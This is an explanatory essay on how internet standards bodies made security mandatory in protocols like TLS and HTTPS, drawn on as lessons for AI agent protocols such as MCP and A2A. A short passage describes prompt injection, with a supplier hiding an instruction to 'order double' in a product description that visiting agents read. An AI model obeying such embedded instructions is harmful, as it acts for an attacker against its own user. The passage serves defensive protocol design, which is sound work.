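# Building safety into AI agent protocols: lessons from how internet standards came to require security

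## How security comes to be optional in a protocol

A protocol is a set of shared rules for the format and order of messages between programs. Web pages, email and video calls depend on protocols, and the designers of the oldest ones included little or no protection against eavesdroppers and impostors. Adding that protection later took about three decades. Since late 2024, technology companies have released a new kind of protocol that connects AI agents to tools, data and each other. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a user or another program. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that these agent protocols risk accumulating the same kind of security gaps, which become harder to fix as more people depend on a protocol.

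### Specifications and the people who follow them

A specification is a document that defines a protocol. It sets out what an implementation, a program that carries out the protocol, must, should or may do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body without formal membership, writes the specifications for most internet protocols and publishes them as numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Browser makers, equipment vendors and volunteers then write the implementations.

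Alvestrand (2004) explains in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* that an IETF standard describes how to do something for those who want to do it, and that the IETF neither mandates nor polices its use. Implementers follow a specification because they want their programs to connect with everyone else's, and Bucknall and colleagues find the same soft power in agent protocols. This incentive works well for message formats. A mail program that sends its commands in the wrong order cannot deliver anything, and its maker finds out within minutes. But a mail program without encryption can still exchange mail with every program that doesn't require it, so its maker hears no complaints.

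The degree of obligation in a specification rests on a few capitalised words. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, gave them their standard definitions:

- **MUST** marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition.
- **SHOULD** marks something that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications.
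- **MAY** marks something truly optional, which one vendor includes because its customers want it and another leaves out.

Bradner told authors to use these words sparingly, and to write MUST only where programs need it to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. MAY also carries a duty, because a product with an optional feature MUST be prepared to work with one that lacks it. This is harmless for a convenience feature, but when the feature is encryption, a product that has it has to be ready to communicate without it.

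Agent protocols use the same vocabulary. In the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), for example, a program that receives a one-way notification MUST NOT reply to it.

### TLS and the five steps

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts a connection and lets one side prove its identity. The browser company Netscape developed its predecessor, SSL, in the 1990s. When a browser opens a TLS connection, the web server sends a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named site. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. The browser's maker chooses which authorities' keys to trust. The browser verifies the signature and the name, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then agree on fresh secret keys, which they use to encrypt everything that follows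 and detect any alteration. HTTPS is HTTP, the protocol of the web, carried over TLS.

How much of this protection reaches a user depends on where a specification places it. There are five possible steps.

| Step | What it means | Who has to act before a connection has protection |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The specification contains no protection | Nobody can |
| Optional | Implementers may include protection or leave it out | The makers of both programs, then the people who run them |
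| Mandatory to implement | Every conforming product must contain protection, though its user may leave it off | The people who run the programs |
| On by default | Protection operates when nobody changes a setting | Nobody |
| Mandatory to use | The protocol does not run without protection | Nobody, and nobody can switch it off |

A person in a café logs in to a library's website over the shared Wi-Fi while someone at the next table captures the traffic. The browser's request contains the address of a page, a username and a password.

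The version of HTTP that the IETF published in 1996 does not protect messages in transit, so an eavesdropper can read the whole request, including any password. An attacker who also controls the Wi-Fi router can change the page that comes back, for instance so that a library's form for paying fines sends the money elsewhere. Neither the browser nor the library can detect the change.

Optional TLS helps only if the makers of the browser and the server both built it in and the library turned it on. Otherwise, an eavesdropper can read as much as they could without it. Once TLS is mandatory to implement, both programs include it, so the library's software no longer prevents the library from using it. But the library still has to obtain a certificate and change a setting, and until it does, the password is sent over the café's network in plain text.

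With TLS on by default, an eavesdropper can see the server's network address, usually the name of the site, and the timing and size of the messages, but not the password or the page. However, many programs that use TLS by default still fall back to plain text when a server lacks it. An attacker who can block messages, not just read them, can make the encrypted attempt fail so that the browser tries again without encryption. This is a downgrade attack, in which interference makes two parties fall back to weaker protection than both support.

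That attack stops working only when TLS is mandatory to use. The attacker can still block the connection, but the person in the café then gets an error message instead of an unprotected connection. The drawback is that honest visitors also can't reach a library that has an old server and no certificate.

Products can be less or more secure than the specification requires. A vendor can ignore a requirement marked MUST, since nobody enforces it, and a company whose browser most people use can turn on a protection that the specification only permits.

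### Why early designers left security out

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Department of Defense opened in late 1969 so that research sites could share computers. In the 1970s its engineers tried to connect networks, including packet radio and satellite links, that had different packet sizes, delays and ways of failing. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) and the Internet Protocol (IP) solved that problem, and on 1 January 1983 they became the only protocols in use on ARPANET.

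The network's designers did not try to protect it against its own users, who were a small, mostly academic community. Public access from home seemed implausible. Some users also thought strong protection was undesirable. Bucknall and colleagues quote the view that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky" for their privacy, because the walls would also obstruct the flow of information and the people inside had the skill to climb them anyway. Encryption devices in the 1980s were also expensive, often slow, hard to administer and rare outside the military.

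The reliance on trust failed publicly on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, an account published thirty years later. Reynolds (1989) reports in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* that the worm spread by using a debugging command left open in a mail program, overflowing the memory of a program that gave out information about users, guessing passwords with the help of a 432-word list, and exploiting "trusted host" features, which let one machine accept commands from another without a password. Many people knew about the holes in the two programs but had not installed fixes.

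University staff cleared the worm from most computers within two or three days. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the internet's technical development, promised to look for ways to make the network more resistant. But it warned that such security could be extremely expensive, and counterproductive if it hindered the free flow of information.

The worm is indirect evidence about protocols, because it relied mainly on coding errors and weak passwords. According to one analysis that Reynolds reviews, the network itself had worked perfectly and the flaws were in application programs. A reader in 1989 could have inferred that better programming would be enough.

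In *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories described flaws that would remain even in a correctly written program. The best known is in how a TCP connection opens. The client sends a starting number, the server replies with its own, and the client must acknowledge the server's number before any data can flow. Many machines running Berkeley's version of Unix accepted commands from a list of trusted machines, which they recognised only by the source address in each packet. A sender can forge that address, but the server's reply then goes to the real trusted machine, so the forger never sees the number it must acknowledge.

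Morris had found a way round this obstacle before writing the worm. Berkeley systems raised the starting number by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for each new connection. An attacker could therefore open an ordinary connection, note its starting number, and calculate the next one. The attacker could then send a forged connection request, followed by a forged acknowledgement and a command, which the server would carry out.

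The TCP specification called for a counter that rose by about 250,000 a second, but in an early Berkeley version it rose by only 128. Machines running that version still connected without trouble. Full compliance would not have stopped the attack, though. Bellovin estimated that an attacker could predict the network's delay to within about 10 milliseconds, which leaves 2,500 possible numbers at the specified rate (250,000 × 0.01). At five seconds a try, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and near-certainty within a day.

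Fifteen years later Bellovin reprinted the paper with a commentary, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*. It concedes that trusting addresses was Berkeley's practice and that no official standard had approved it. TCP had never guaranteed unguessable sequence numbers, and the error was to build a login system that relied on them. Bellovin had by then proposed a cryptographic way of choosing the numbers, but its adoption disappointed him. The method added a little work to every connection, and the operators of large web servers cared how many connections they could accept per second.

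By 2004, other protocols had gained protection, often as an option. Most people who collected their email through the protocol POP did not use its encrypted variant. Few people used the authentication option in DHCP, which assigns a computer its network address, partly because anyone able to attack DHCP could attack the local network just as easily in other ways. Bellovin thought the general trend was good, and the IETF had begun to reject some insecure designs. He considered coding bugs temporary but protocol flaws very hard to fix, because the new version must still work with equipment already installed.

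### What MCP and A2A do

The two agent protocols that matter most here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

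*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant whose manager agent must order an ingredient urgently. The agent first checks what is in stock by calling a tool on the inventory system's MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents, and each tool has a described input and output. The tool returns the stock figures.

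The manager agent uses A2A to buy the ingredient from a supplier's agent. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, which describes what its agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires of callers. The manager agent sends its request, which becomes a task with its own identifier. The supplier's agent may work on the task over several exchanges, report progress, or propose a substitute if the ingredient has run out. It decides how to do the work, and the restaurant sees only the messages and the result.

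Both exchanges carry the same risks as HTTP in the café. Someone on the network might read or alter the order, and someone might pose as the supplier. A2A can use existing protections, since production deployments run over TLS and a supplier can sign its Agent Card so that others can detect changes to it. Unlike the library's visitor, the restaurant relies on an agent that makes decisions, which creates another problem.

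### Security and safety

Security is defence against attackers, while safety means that an AI agent does not cause harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. Security has failed if a criminal changes the delivery address on the restaurant's order. But if the manager agent misreads the stock figures and orders 400 kilograms of fish instead of 40, no attacker is involved, and TLS will deliver the mistaken order unaltered to the right supplier.

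Prompt injection falls under both headings. It is text that makes an agent reading it follow someone other than its user. A dishonest supplier could put an instruction to order double in its product description, and an encrypted, authenticated connection would deliver it to visiting agents intact. Bucknall and colleagues compare such attacks to phishing, which exploits the person rather than the protocol. They add that human susceptibility to scams changes little, while developers replace the models inside agents every few months, which may make the agents more or less susceptible. They consider authentication and authorisation essential for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) but unlikely to be sufficient. According to its documentation, MCP does not dictate how applications use AI models.

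Even so, some protections guard against both attacks and accidents. At Bell Labs, Bellovin once traced a network failure to a new workstation that someone had plugged into the wrong cable, where it had assigned itself the router's address. This was an accident, but an attacker could have done the same on purpose, and a check on which machine may claim that address would have stopped both. A spending limit that the supplier's system enforces would likewise block an oversized order from either a thief or an agent that made a mistake. Such a limit depends on authorisation, the question of what a party may do once others know who it is. By 2004, Bellovin thought this was often the crucial question.

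## How the IETF came to require security in its own standards

By 2004, IETF participants had spent about a decade working out what they could demand of specification authors. Bellovin wrote that year that the IETF had begun to reject some insecure designs. Under the earliest rule, authors had only to write about security.

### The security section

In August 1989, nine months after the Morris worm, Jon Postel, the editor of the RFC series, published instructions for laying out an RFC, down to the number of characters in a line. These instructions, *Request for Comments on Request for Comments* (Postel, 1989), did not ask authors to discuss security. This requirement first appeared in October 1993, when Postel wrote in *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) that "All RFCs must contain a section near the end of the document" discussing the security considerations of their subject. The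 next edition, RFC 2223 (Postel and Reynolds, 1997), kept the sentence word for word.

An author could satisfy this rule in one line. Postel and Reynolds did so themselves by stating that their document "raises no security issues". As a sample of correct layout, they reprinted an April Fools' specification for sending packets by bird. Its security section begins "Security is not generally a problem in normal operation", but recommends encrypting data when the birds are used in a tactical environment.

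In early 1997 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) held a workshop on security. A draft the IAB published from the workshop reported a consensus that a new protocol must not worsen the security of the internet as a whole. RFC authors got full guidance on writing about security only in July 2003, in RFC 3552, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. In it, Rescorla and Korver (2003) admitted that the security considerations sections of RFCs had historically been "relatively weak".

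Their remedy began with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. Designers should assume that the computers at both ends are sound but that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" and can read, remove, change or forge any packet. Someone who controls the café's Wi-Fi router is close to this attacker. Authors MUST then describe:

- which attacks are out of scope, "and why!"
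- which of the remaining attacks would succeed against the protocol
- which of them the protocol protects against

Authors must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (sending a captured message again), the insertion, deletion and modification of messages, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two parties and poses to each as the other. If they write that the protocol should run over another security protocol, they must also specify what protection that layer has to supply. They may not assume a firewall. The section must cover use across the global internet, even if only to justify leaving it out of scope.

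These rules do not require a protocol to resist every attack, and an honest account of a weak design would satisfy most of them. But Rescorla and Korver also wrote that the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the IETF's standards, will generally not approve protocols "which do not provide for strong authentication". Strong authentication was the one protection that designers had to provide as well as discuss.

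### The Danvers decision

The IETF had by then also adopted a rule about the protocols themselves, which grew out of a dispute over American export law. In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. Netscape wanted to sell its browser abroad and agreed with the government to give foreign users a version of SSL with 40-bit keys, as Bellovin recounts in an essay for RFC 9446, *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* by Farrell, Badii and colleagues (2023). The American encryption standard of 1976 already used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the export version was 65,536 (2¹⁶) times easier to search than one with 56-bit keys.

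In April 1995, at an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, the IESG asked participants whether IETF standards should support this "export grade" security. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, records an overwhelming consensus for "the best security available, regardless of national policies". People at the IETF came to call this the Danvers Doctrine, and over the following years they broadened it from a decision about key lengths into a principle that all IETF protocols should operate securely. Schiller's document, RFC 3365, made the principle a Best Current Practice, the class of RFC in which the IETF records its own rules. Under RFC 3365, IETF standard protocols "MUST make use of appropriate strong security mechanisms".

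In a section titled "MUST is for Implementors", Schiller explained that this MUST covered what a product has to contain, not what its user has to switch on. He had often heard the objection that a protocol meant only for a protected network, such as a company's internal one, needs no security. He replied that nobody can predict where a protocol will be used. Programs written for closed networks often end up on the internet, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to fix them. That is a good reason to build protection into every product, but a much weaker reason to run it on a network that really is isolated, where it may slow things down and bring little benefit. Schiller therefore thought it "completely reasonable" for users to disable security features, and by users he meant anyone who deploys the technology, including a whole enterprise.

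He also allowed the kind of protection to vary. A building's heating controls probably don't need to keep their messages secret, since few people care who learns that a vent has opened. But the controls do need to verify who sent a command and that nobody altered it, or an intruder could set the temperature.

The doctrine made security "mandatory to implement" in IETF protocols, but many of the people who ran the programs left it turned off. Looking back at how much traffic was still unencrypted in 2013, Bellovin writes, "The standards have long existed; what was missing was adoption."

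### Two refusals

The Danvers meeting settled what the IETF would standardise, but governments could still restrict what people used. In August 1996 the IETF's two leadership bodies, the IAB and the IESG, published RFC 1984, which opposed export controls, limits on key length, bans on encryption, and key escrow, in which a government or another third party holds users' private keys (IAB and IESG, 1996). Their case was mostly technical. They wrote that "systems that are breakable by one country will be breakable by others" and that escrow creates "new points of vulnerability that can and will be attacked". Anyone with access to an escrowed signing key could impersonate its owner, and a defendant could claim that the government had forged the evidence. Serious criminals could evade escrow by first encrypting their messages with another system.

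The argument about weak keys has held up. A softening of the export rules gave browsers a mode that used strong encryption only with financial institutions, and according to Bellovin this hybrid led to weaknesses that researchers discovered some 20 years later. The IETF's influence on the law is less clear. In December 1998 the IAB, part of the IETF's leadership, was still using its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) to "deplore" new limits on encryption software in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Washington did loosen its rules drastically, but Bellovin attributes much of that change to American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. When key escrow returned to public debate in 2015, the IETF made the 1996 text a Best Current Practice without changing a word. The IETF's *Recognising RFC1984 as a BCP* says the text's principles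 had "held up well".

The second refusal concerned wiretapping. Makers of telephone equipment had long built in wiretapping features for the police, often because the law required them to, and by 1999 the IETF was working on telephone calls over the internet. Participants in a group standardising communication between the parts of a telephone switch asked whether they should add such features, which the IETF had never done. The IETF's managers opened a mailing list, which drew nearly 500 subscribers, and then put the question to a meeting in Washington, where twenty-nine people spoke. In a show of hands, many opposed the features and very few supported them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained.

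The outcome was RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), in which the IAB and IESG stated that the IETF "has decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping" when it creates and maintains standards. They argued on practical grounds that an international body is the wrong place to design for laws that differ from country to country. They also argued that a wiretap function makes a protocol more complex and has to operate without alerting the sender, so a system that contains one is less secure even when nobody is using it. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its participants did not agree and because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". It also encouraged anyone who designed a wiretap mechanism to publish it so that others could check it for flaws.

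In their refusal, the two bodies defined wiretapping as the deliberate targeting of someone's communications. Random monitoring of a large population did not count unless somebody then filtered the results for particular people.

### The Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first of a long series of articles based on secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden had passed to journalists. The articles described taps on communications lines and the large-scale collection of metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. They also disclosed that the agency had tampered with a major cryptographic standard. Internet engineers had known that such surveillance was possible, but Farrell, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin who was then on the IESG, writes that its scale alarmed and annoyed them. Badii, a human rights researcher,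 notes in the same collection that many had assumed that watching everyone all the time would cost too much.

IETF participants discussed the matter informally in Berlin in July and set up a mailing list in August. In November they held a crowded session on "hardening the Internet" in Vancouver. *IETF 88* (2013), an attendee's account, describes the whole meeting as "really about defending the Internet from those attacking it". A workshop in London early the next year drew 150 engineers and had a waiting list.

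Agreeing on a written rule was harder. The final call for comments on a document of a few pages produced more than 1,000 emails. Most people accepted the document's message, but some objected to writing it into the IETF's procedures. They argued that the IETF should keep out of politics, that businesses and prisons have legitimate reasons to monitor traffic, and that the IESG's security reviewers would gain another way to block documents. The IETF published the document in May 2014 as RFC 7258, another Best Current Practice.

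*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, often covert surveillance through the intrusive gathering of messages or of data about them, and sets the rule that it "should be mitigated in the design of IETF protocols, where possible". It uses "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a protocol can't distinguish a benevolent eavesdropper from a criminal, so any defence against one has to work against both. The definition covers the indiscriminate collection that the wiretapping definition had left out, and it applies to companies as well as governments.

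### What RFC 7258 asks of authors

Developers of a specification need "to be able to describe how they have considered" pervasive monitoring and, where relevant, to justify related design decisions. Suppose a group designs a chat protocol in which the network can see the recipient of every message. Under the earlier guidelines, the group could encrypt the text and concentrate on impostors and eavesdroppers. Now it should also be able to explain why the recipient has to be visible, since someone who records millions of these messages can work out who knows whom. Robachevsky (2014), in *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*, says that the techniques of compromise were old, but their new scale created new requirements to protect metadata and expose less data. Farrell and Tschofenig advise getting these questions reviewed early, because changing a protocol's architecture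 late takes a great deal of work.

The obligation is limited. Authors don't have to add a new section, but they need "a good answer" if someone asks. They don't have to encrypt anything in particular, and RFC 7258 names no techniques because techniques change. Mitigation means making surveillance more expensive or easier to detect, rather than preventing it. Some monitoring is useful for managing networks or filtering spam, and the document rules out "making networks unmanageable" to protect privacy. A group could therefore consider the problem, leave data exposed and still comply if its reasons satisfied the reviewers. Farrell and Tschofenig also concede that law and politics are outside the IETF's scope.

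Six months later, in a statement of 13 November 2014, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2014) went further and called on designers, developers and operators to "make encryption the norm for Internet traffic". It wanted new protocols to prefer encryption to plain text and developers to ship products "encrypted by default". Schiller had been content to give users the option of turning protection on, but the IAB wanted them to be protected without doing anything. However, the IAB could only urge and encourage, and its statement contains no MUST. The IAB also acknowledged that many tools for managing traffic, detecting intruders and stopping spam relied on reading unencrypted data and had no replacement yet.

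The IAB also considered encryption useful without authentication, which is proof of who is at the other end. In the café, such encryption would stop someone who only listens, but not someone who controls the router and can pose as the library. Denker (2014), in *IAB Statement on Internet Confidentiality*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, compared it to pushing a wheelbarrow of cash through a bad neighbourhood under a tarpaulin, with a sign asking people not to eavesdrop on it. His criticism is right about attackers who are willing to interfere with a connection, but unauthenticated encryption still makes pervasive monitoring harder. An agency that could otherwise copy everyone's traffic passively would have to interfere with each connection, which takes more resources and is easier to notice.

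### How reviewers enforce the rules

These rules have force because a specification needs the IESG's approval to become an IETF standard. The group's members, called Area Directors, are responsible for fields such as routing, transport and security, and they vote by posting a position on each document. According to *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023), a position called DISCUSS blocks a document from becoming an RFC until the IESG has discussed the issue. A director who posts a DISCUSS must publish the reasons. According to BTW Media's *The IESG DISCUSS that can stop a standard*, it can mean that the director "cannot in good conscience" send the document forward unless its authors fix specified problems. Even documents that are not standards need at least one "Yes" and no DISCUSS under the IESG's procedures.

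A single Security Area Director can therefore hold up a protocol whose authors have not adequately addressed eavesdropping or surveillance. This power gives authors a reason to deal with security before the document reaches the vote. Most organisations that publish technical guidance have no comparable check.

Scrutiny is uneven, though. The IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) says directors face around 7 to 14 documents every two weeks, or roughly 200 to 400 pages, and acknowledges that they know and care more about some protocols than others. Counting DISCUSS positions would not show how well the system works, because a high number could mean either vigilance or that blocking has become routine, as BTW Media points out. The power to block documents also rests on the steering group's own statements, since no RFC defines the balloting system. In 2023 Nottingham proposed putting the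 criteria under the control of the IETF's participants, as his notice of the draft's new version (2023) explains.

### Ten years later

Farrell judged in 2023 that the engineers "got a lot right". Much of the work after 2013 reduced how much plain text an observer on the network can read. The IETF developed a new version of TLS that hides more of the opening exchange, and ways to encrypt the lookups that translate site names into addresses. Outside the IETF, free certificates helped spread HTTPS, and the major mail services went from sending most mail between servers in plain text to encrypting more than 90% of it. Some efforts failed. For example, a plan to add encryption to a technique that carriers use to move traffic attracted too little interest.

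It is uncertain how much of this the rule caused. Farrell, who co-wrote RFC 7258, acknowledges that work on the new TLS began mainly because researchers had found ways to attack the old versions. Working groups have cited the rule to justify extra work on privacy, which is direct evidence that it influenced specifications. The evidence suggests that deployment owed more to the disclosures themselves and to the companies and volunteers who acted on them.

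Farrell is also far from satisfied. He thinks that many of the advertising industry's schemes for collecting data count as pervasive monitoring under RFC 7258, yet engineers, many of whom work for the companies concerned, have not treated them as an attack. No internet protocol can prevent some of the worst practices, such as the sharing of people's data between companies' own systems.

Badii doubts that the disclosures did much for human rights. Their effect is very hard to measure, but they did not reduce the number of internet shutdowns or make governments less eager to control the internet within their borders. Badii grants that they helped to overcome technical hesitations about privacy. But often the law or the market keeps people from using a protocol that already exists. For example, the IETF tried to replace the system of public records of domain name owners with one that would protect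 the owners' personal data. Its first attempts were too hard to implement or otherwise failed. A workable protocol followed, but the body that coordinates domain names did not have to consider requiring it until the European Union enacted its data protection law. Rights can also conflict. Encrypted name lookups help people evade censorship, but critics object that they make it harder to protect children online and for the police to do their work.

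On 3 January 2023, John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson, an IETF participant, started a mailing-list thread titled *Ten years after Snowden (2013 - 2023), is IETF keeping its promises?* He agreed that the average level of privacy in new RFCs had risen, but thought the minimum was still too low. He complained that the IETF was still publishing standards without forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a key from using it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The IETF was also letting old standards keep the same formal status as new ones after their protections had fallen behind good practice.

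The IETF applies its rules before publication, when the IESG examines a document. An approved standard does not come back for a vote unless somebody proposes to change it. Bellovin gives the example of an RFC that specified 1,024-bit numbers for a cryptographic calculation. Nobody revised it when computers became fast enough to make attacks feasible. The IETF's security guidelines, which date from 2003, have aged too. A proposed replacement, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Nir and Westerlund, 2016), expired as a draft in 2017.

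The IETF can reclassify an old RFC as "Historic", and the IESG issued a statement on doing so in July 2014. Preuß Mattsson found it very hard in practice to change a document's status. He asked whether old standards should lose their status automatically unless participants agreed that they still offered good security and privacy. The people who want to keep a standard would then have to do the work, rather than those who want to retire it. Wood (2023) objected in the same thread that engineering involves many trade-offs besides security and that the discussion had paid little attention to forward compatibility. Preuß Mattsson also wanted the IETF to review its record since 2013, and Niels ten Oever, a researcher on human rights and protocols, suggested that the IAB could do it.

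## HTTPS: from payment pages to the whole web

The IETF could use its rules to put encryption into a specification, but it could not make website owners switch it on. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s to protect payments and passwords, and the IETF published a specification for it, RFC 2818, in May 2000. The payment card industry required HTTPS for card transactions, but nobody required it for news sites, search engines or library catalogues.

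The web too began among scientists, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues. Its later users faced government surveillance, internet providers that inserted advertisements into pages, and network devices that inserted malicious code. Yet in February 2017 about half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default.

### Why most sites stayed with HTTP

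A site needed a certificate, and most certificates cost money. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues about the free authority they founded, reports that the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate for one name in mid-2015. A wildcard certificate, which covers all the names under a domain, averaged $766. Browsers treated a $69 certificate the same as a $399 one. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to revoke them. The fee became a problem in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed exposed servers' private keys and many sites had to replace their certificates at once.

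Installing a certificate also took skill. In December 2015, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues gave 28 students two hours to set up HTTPS on Apache, the most common web server (*I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, 2017). The students had taken security courses and scored highly on a qualifying quiz, and 17 had configured TLS before. The task was also easier than in real life, because the researchers built a simple mock certificate authority that didn't require payment or proof of control over a domain.

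Four students still had no valid configuration when time ran out. Only four earned a full A on a widely used grading scale, and most of the others got a B. The students consulted 60 web pages on average, and one consulted 147. Fourteen entered the site's name incorrectly when they requested a certificate. Two encrypted their private keys with the passphrases "abc123" and "pass".

Students in a laboratory may do worse than administrators with more time, so Krombholz and colleagues also interviewed seven professional security auditors. The auditors often found similarly weak set-ups in companies. They said that administrators feared losing visitors with old browsers, though in most cases nobody had examined this excuse closely. Administrators also had to renew certificates every year or so. About a fifth of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them, and visitors then saw a browser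 warning.

Site owners also worried about speed. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times over HTTP and 20 times over HTTPS. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90% of the sites and at least 1.2 seconds for a quarter of them. On fibre, it added more than half a second for 40%. Part of the delay came from the extra messages that open a TLS connection. Encryption also stopped mobile carriers from answering requests with stored copies of popular files, which one large European carrier had been doing for 14.9% of requests.

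Encryption, however, had come to add little work for servers. Gmail's engineers reported that it accounted for less than 1% of their machines' processing load. Most people who ran servers therefore no longer had good reason to fear that encryption would slow them down, though the fear was still reasonable for visitors on poor connections.

A site's owner could solve all these problems and still be unable to switch, because a modern page contains material from many other companies. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues found that the front page of the *Washington Post* made 262 requests to 41 hosts. Browsers refuse to run a script that arrives over HTTP on an HTTPS page, since an attacker could alter the script and take over the page. If an advertising network offered its scripts only over HTTP, a newspaper that moved to HTTPS would lose that network's advertisements.

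Site owners also had little incentive to adopt HTTPS. They had to spend money and time on it and deal with broken pages, while their visitors suffered most of the harm from eavesdropping. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blames the delay on a combination of technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

### Firesheep, HSTS and the federal mandate

In October 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Many sites at the time encrypted only the login page. After checking the password, the site gave the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identified the logged-in user, and the browser sent this cookie in plain text with every request. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it and take over the account without knowing the password. Firesheep listed the accounts it captured in a sidebar, and its user could take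 one over by clicking on it.

The attack was old, but Firesheep made it available to people with no technical knowledge. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option in January 2011, and Twitter made it the default in February 2012. The timing suggests that Firesheep contributed to these changes, though Gmail had already switched to HTTPS by default in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep's release.

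Visitors to sites that had adopted HTTPS were still open to attack. When a visitor types a library's address, the browser may send its first request over HTTP, and the library's server redirects it to HTTPS. An attacker who controls the café's router can intercept that first request and keep the visitor on an unencrypted copy of the site. To prevent this, the IETF published HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) in November 2012. It lets a server instruct the browser to use only HTTPS for a stated period, such as a year. Until the period ends, the browser converts every HTTP request for the site to HTTPS and does not let the visitor click past a certificate error.

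HSTS thus lets a single site make encryption mandatory to use without waiting for the rest of the web. It doesn't protect a browser's first visit, because an attacker can remove the instruction before it arrives. Browser makers therefore ship a built-in list of sites that have asked browsers to use HTTPS from the first visit. Few sites adopted either measure at first. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 3% of about a million sites used HSTS and only 0.3% were on the built-in list. An auditor in the Krombholz study remarked that HSTS was rare even though it was easy to deploy and didn't harm compatibility.

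In June 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-15-13, which required every public federal website, even those with nothing sensitive on them, to serve its pages only over HTTPS, with HSTS, by the end of 2016. The memorandum did not apply to private sites, but contractors and hosting companies that wanted government work had to support HTTPS.

### Free certificates and ACME

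Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the work involved. In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, was designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden article, and opened the service to the public on 3 December 2015.

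The protocol is called ACME, and the IETF later standardised it as RFC 8555. Suppose the library wants a certificate. It installs an ACME client, a program that handles the whole exchange:

1. The client creates an account key and asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the library's domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that contains a random string.
3. The client combines the string with a fingerprint of its account key and places the result in a file at a fixed address on the library's website.
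4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are correct, whoever holds the account key also controls the website.
5. The client creates a separate key pair for the site and sends a signed request that contains the public key. Let's Encrypt signs and returns the certificate.
6. The client installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

The library can also prove control by adding a record to its entry in the domain name system, which is the only method that Let's Encrypt accepts for wildcard certificates. No employee of the authority takes part in the check or can override it. Certificates last 90 days. Aas and colleagues chose this period because few people want to renew by hand every quarter, although manual renewal is still possible. They acknowledge that, even with automation, an attacker who can interfere with traffic between Let's Encrypt and a website may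 be able to pass the check fraudulently.

Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Usability Evaluation of Let’s Encrypt and Certbot*, tested how much the automation helped. They asked 31 computer science students to secure a server both with the ACME client Certbot and in the traditional way, in random order. With Certbot, 28 students (90%) succeeded, compared with 16 (52%) in the traditional way. Those 16 all succeeded with Certbot too, and their median time was 18 minutes with it and 65 minutes without it.

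Most failures on the traditional route came from configuring Apache rather than from cryptography, which explains why Certbot, which edits the configuration files itself, made such a difference. But Certbot made one mistake more common. Thirteen students who used it obtained a certificate that covered the site's address with "www" or without it, but not both, compared with four who took the traditional route. Some visitors to those sites would have seen a warning.

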